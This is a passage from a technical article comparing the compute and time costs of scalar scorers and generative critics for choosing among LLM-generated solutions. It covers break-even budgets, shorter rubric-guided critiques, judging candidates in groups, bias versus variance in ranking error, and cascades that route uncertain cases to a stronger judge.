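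With one critique per candidate, the hybrids beat the critic at every pool size up to 128. With two critiques per candidate, its best setting, the critic beat the hybrids above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes per problem on one Nvidia H100 chip. By the compute figures above, that budget covers about 34 scored candidates, or eight or nine with two critiques each. The critic has too few candidates to choose from when the budget is smaller. At larger budgets, extra candidates add little, and better judgments improve accuracy more.

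The largest lead that Montgomery and colleagues report for the hybrids, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is misleading because the critic had only one solution to consider. According to their timings, the system took all 13.8 minutes to write that solution (273 seconds) and critique it twice (552 seconds). In the same time, the scorer could choose among about 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, when the critic had about four candidates, the lead was only 2.8 points.

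The critic is also much larger than the scorer. By the rule of 2P operations per token, its size multiplies the compute by about 21, and processing more tokens multiplies it by another 3.6. A scorer as large as the critic would add roughly 40% to the compute instead of 2%. Because the experiment compares a small scorer with a large critic, it doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique. With a smaller critic, the break-even point could have been considerably higher or lower.

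Even a scalar scorer can use more compute than the generator if the generator is small. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates compute by counting every token once for each model that processes it. One of its pairings has a 3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter step scorer. By that estimate, scoring a solution takes more than twice as much compute as writing it.

Scorers have a greater advantage in time than in FLOPs, because a model can read all the tokens of a solution in parallel but has to write a critique one token at a time. Scoring 32 solutions took 1.66 seconds, or 0.1% of the time spent generating them, while writing two critiques of each took 3,424 seconds. Lee and colleagues also found that scalar scoring was about a hundred times faster than writing ten critiques per solution.

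That speed lets a system check answers while the generator is still writing, which would be impractical with a critic that takes two minutes per judgment. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues asked for a provisional answer each time a solution reached the word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction in a reasoning model's output. Their multi-sequence scorer rated these answers, and the system stopped all 64 solutions as soon as one score passed a threshold. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the one-at-a-time scorers with less than half the tokens. The 7-billion-parameter step scorer looked fairly efficient when the researchers counted only the generator's tokens, but did much worse when they measured time.

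In a short online summary, Montgomery and colleagues note that the same trade-off arises in reinforcement learning. A critic may give more reliable rewards, but the compute it uses limits how many attempts the generator can make at each problem.

### Cheaper critiques

Reducing λ or V makes critiques more competitive, and shorter critiques aren't always worse. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested different prompts for judging proofs with Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model. Adding a grading rubric to one prompt cut the average response from 6,150 tokens to 4,796 and raised F1 from 54.8 to 70.8. Adding one to another prompt cut the average from 7,466 tokens to 4,904 and raised F1 from 47.4 to 71.2. Perhaps the model had been using many of its tokens to determine what counted as an error.

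Checking can also take fewer tokens than solving. On the 181 fairly easy problems described earlier, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o solving the problems with GPT-4o checking Qwen3-4B's solutions. Both approaches reached the same accuracy, but GPT-4o used 483 tokens per problem to solve and 193 to check. These figures exclude Qwen3-4B's tokens, so the saving matters most to someone who runs a small model cheaply and pays for a large one.

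Another way to save computation is to judge several candidates in one response. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two models choose among 128 of their own solutions. The method divides the solutions into random groups of four, scores each group in one response, then reshuffles the solutions and repeats. A round takes 32 responses instead of 128, and the model can compare solutions directly. The researchers measured cost in dollars, including the cost of the tokens the model reads.

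On contest math and puzzles, judging solutions in groups raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the better of two older methods, one that judged solutions singly and one that compared similar solutions in pairs. It matched the better older method's best result with 17% to 41% less computation. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached similar accuracy, though one of the two models got there with 18% less computation. Groups of eight led to more consistent mistakes on code, possibly because comparing so many programs at once is harder.

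The same work measures how much of the error repeated judging can't remove. Let p be the chance that the scores rank a particular wrong solution above a particular correct one. This error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call the first part squared bias and the second variance. If p is 0.3, the parts are 0.09 and 0.21. Averaging more judgments removes the variance, but the model still misranks the pairs it usually ranks wrongly, as in critique voting. They estimate that with enough compute, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. At the largest budgets, the selected solution was correct, on average, 14.3 percentage points less often than a perfect selector's choice would have been. They didn't include a scalar scorer, so the result applies only to models that judge their own solutions.

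### Sending only doubtful cases to a critic

A system can also let a cheap scorer judge everything and call a critic only when the scorer is unsure. If scoring a case costs s, a critique costs c and a share q of the cases goes to the critic, the average cost per case is

s + qc

A critique takes 76 times as much compute as a score, so scoring every solution and critiquing one in five takes about a fifth of the compute needed to critique them all. How much accuracy this preserves depends on whether the scorer gives intermediate scores to the solutions it misjudges. In the original cable example, the $42 solution scored 0.999, so it would probably never have reached the critic.

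Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system for pairs of responses. The scorer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 general preference pairs. It reads both responses and outputs a preference and a measure of how unfamiliar the pair is compared with its training data. Pairs whose unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table shows accuracy on the math and code parts of RM-Bench and the time needed for the whole benchmark.

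| Share of pairs sent | How the pairs were chosen | Math | Code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None sent | 59.5% | 54.2% | 518 s |
| 26.7% | Most uncertain | 73.8% | 68.7% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | Most uncertain | 83.5% | 78.3% | 3,007 s |
| 44.1% | At random | 76.8% | 69.9% | 2,615 s |
| 100% | All sent | 95.7% | 87.8% | 5,642 s |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement on math and slightly more on code. DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs, so this took 53% of the time needed to judge every pair. Sending the uncertain pairs also worked much better than sending the same number at random. Part of that advantage may come from sending more math and code pairs and fewer safety pairs, on which the scorer was already 91% accurate.

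In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model give several quick answers and write out its reasoning only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the benchmark samples didn't need the longer reasoning. But checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Single-pass models have improved a lot since then, so a critic has less room to improve on their accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which, much like direct verifiers, answer set questions about a text with probabilities and write nothing. The best of them scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%.

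Sending the least confident 41% of one decision model's JudgeBench verdicts to Opus 5.5 gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone on the same items. A weaker first model, Kev-4B, sent 67% and still scored five points below Opus alone. Confidence thresholds chosen on practice items did not work reliably on test items. On RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen for Jev, a strong model, sent nothing to Opus. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labeled examples of the kind the system will judge.

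Subramanian also compared models of the same size, which the experiment with Heimdall did not do. Kev-4B and the ordinary language model Qwen3.5-4B come from the same base model. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B scored 66.6%, and Qwen scored 65.6% when it gave only a verdict. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning first, Qwen reached 84.0%, about 17 points more than Kev-4B. On a laptop, Qwen with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, roughly 170 times as long as Kev-4B's 0.70 seconds.

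A system can avoid most of the cost of reasoning by doing it once per problem instead of once per response. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer to each question, and decision models then checked whether each of 16 responses agreed with it. On 180 questions with a single right answer, the decision models picked a correct response 87.2% to 92.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 reached 91.2% when it reasoned about every response separately. With Jev as the decision model, the reference method cost $0.0051 per question, about one-sixteenth of the $0.0827 it cost to have GPT-5.6 reason about every response.

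However, this method mostly consists of solving the problem again, so someone who needs only the answer could use GPT-5.6's reference directly. The method makes more sense for grading many attempts, as in training. It also needs a final answer to compare, so it doesn't directly apply to programs or proofs.
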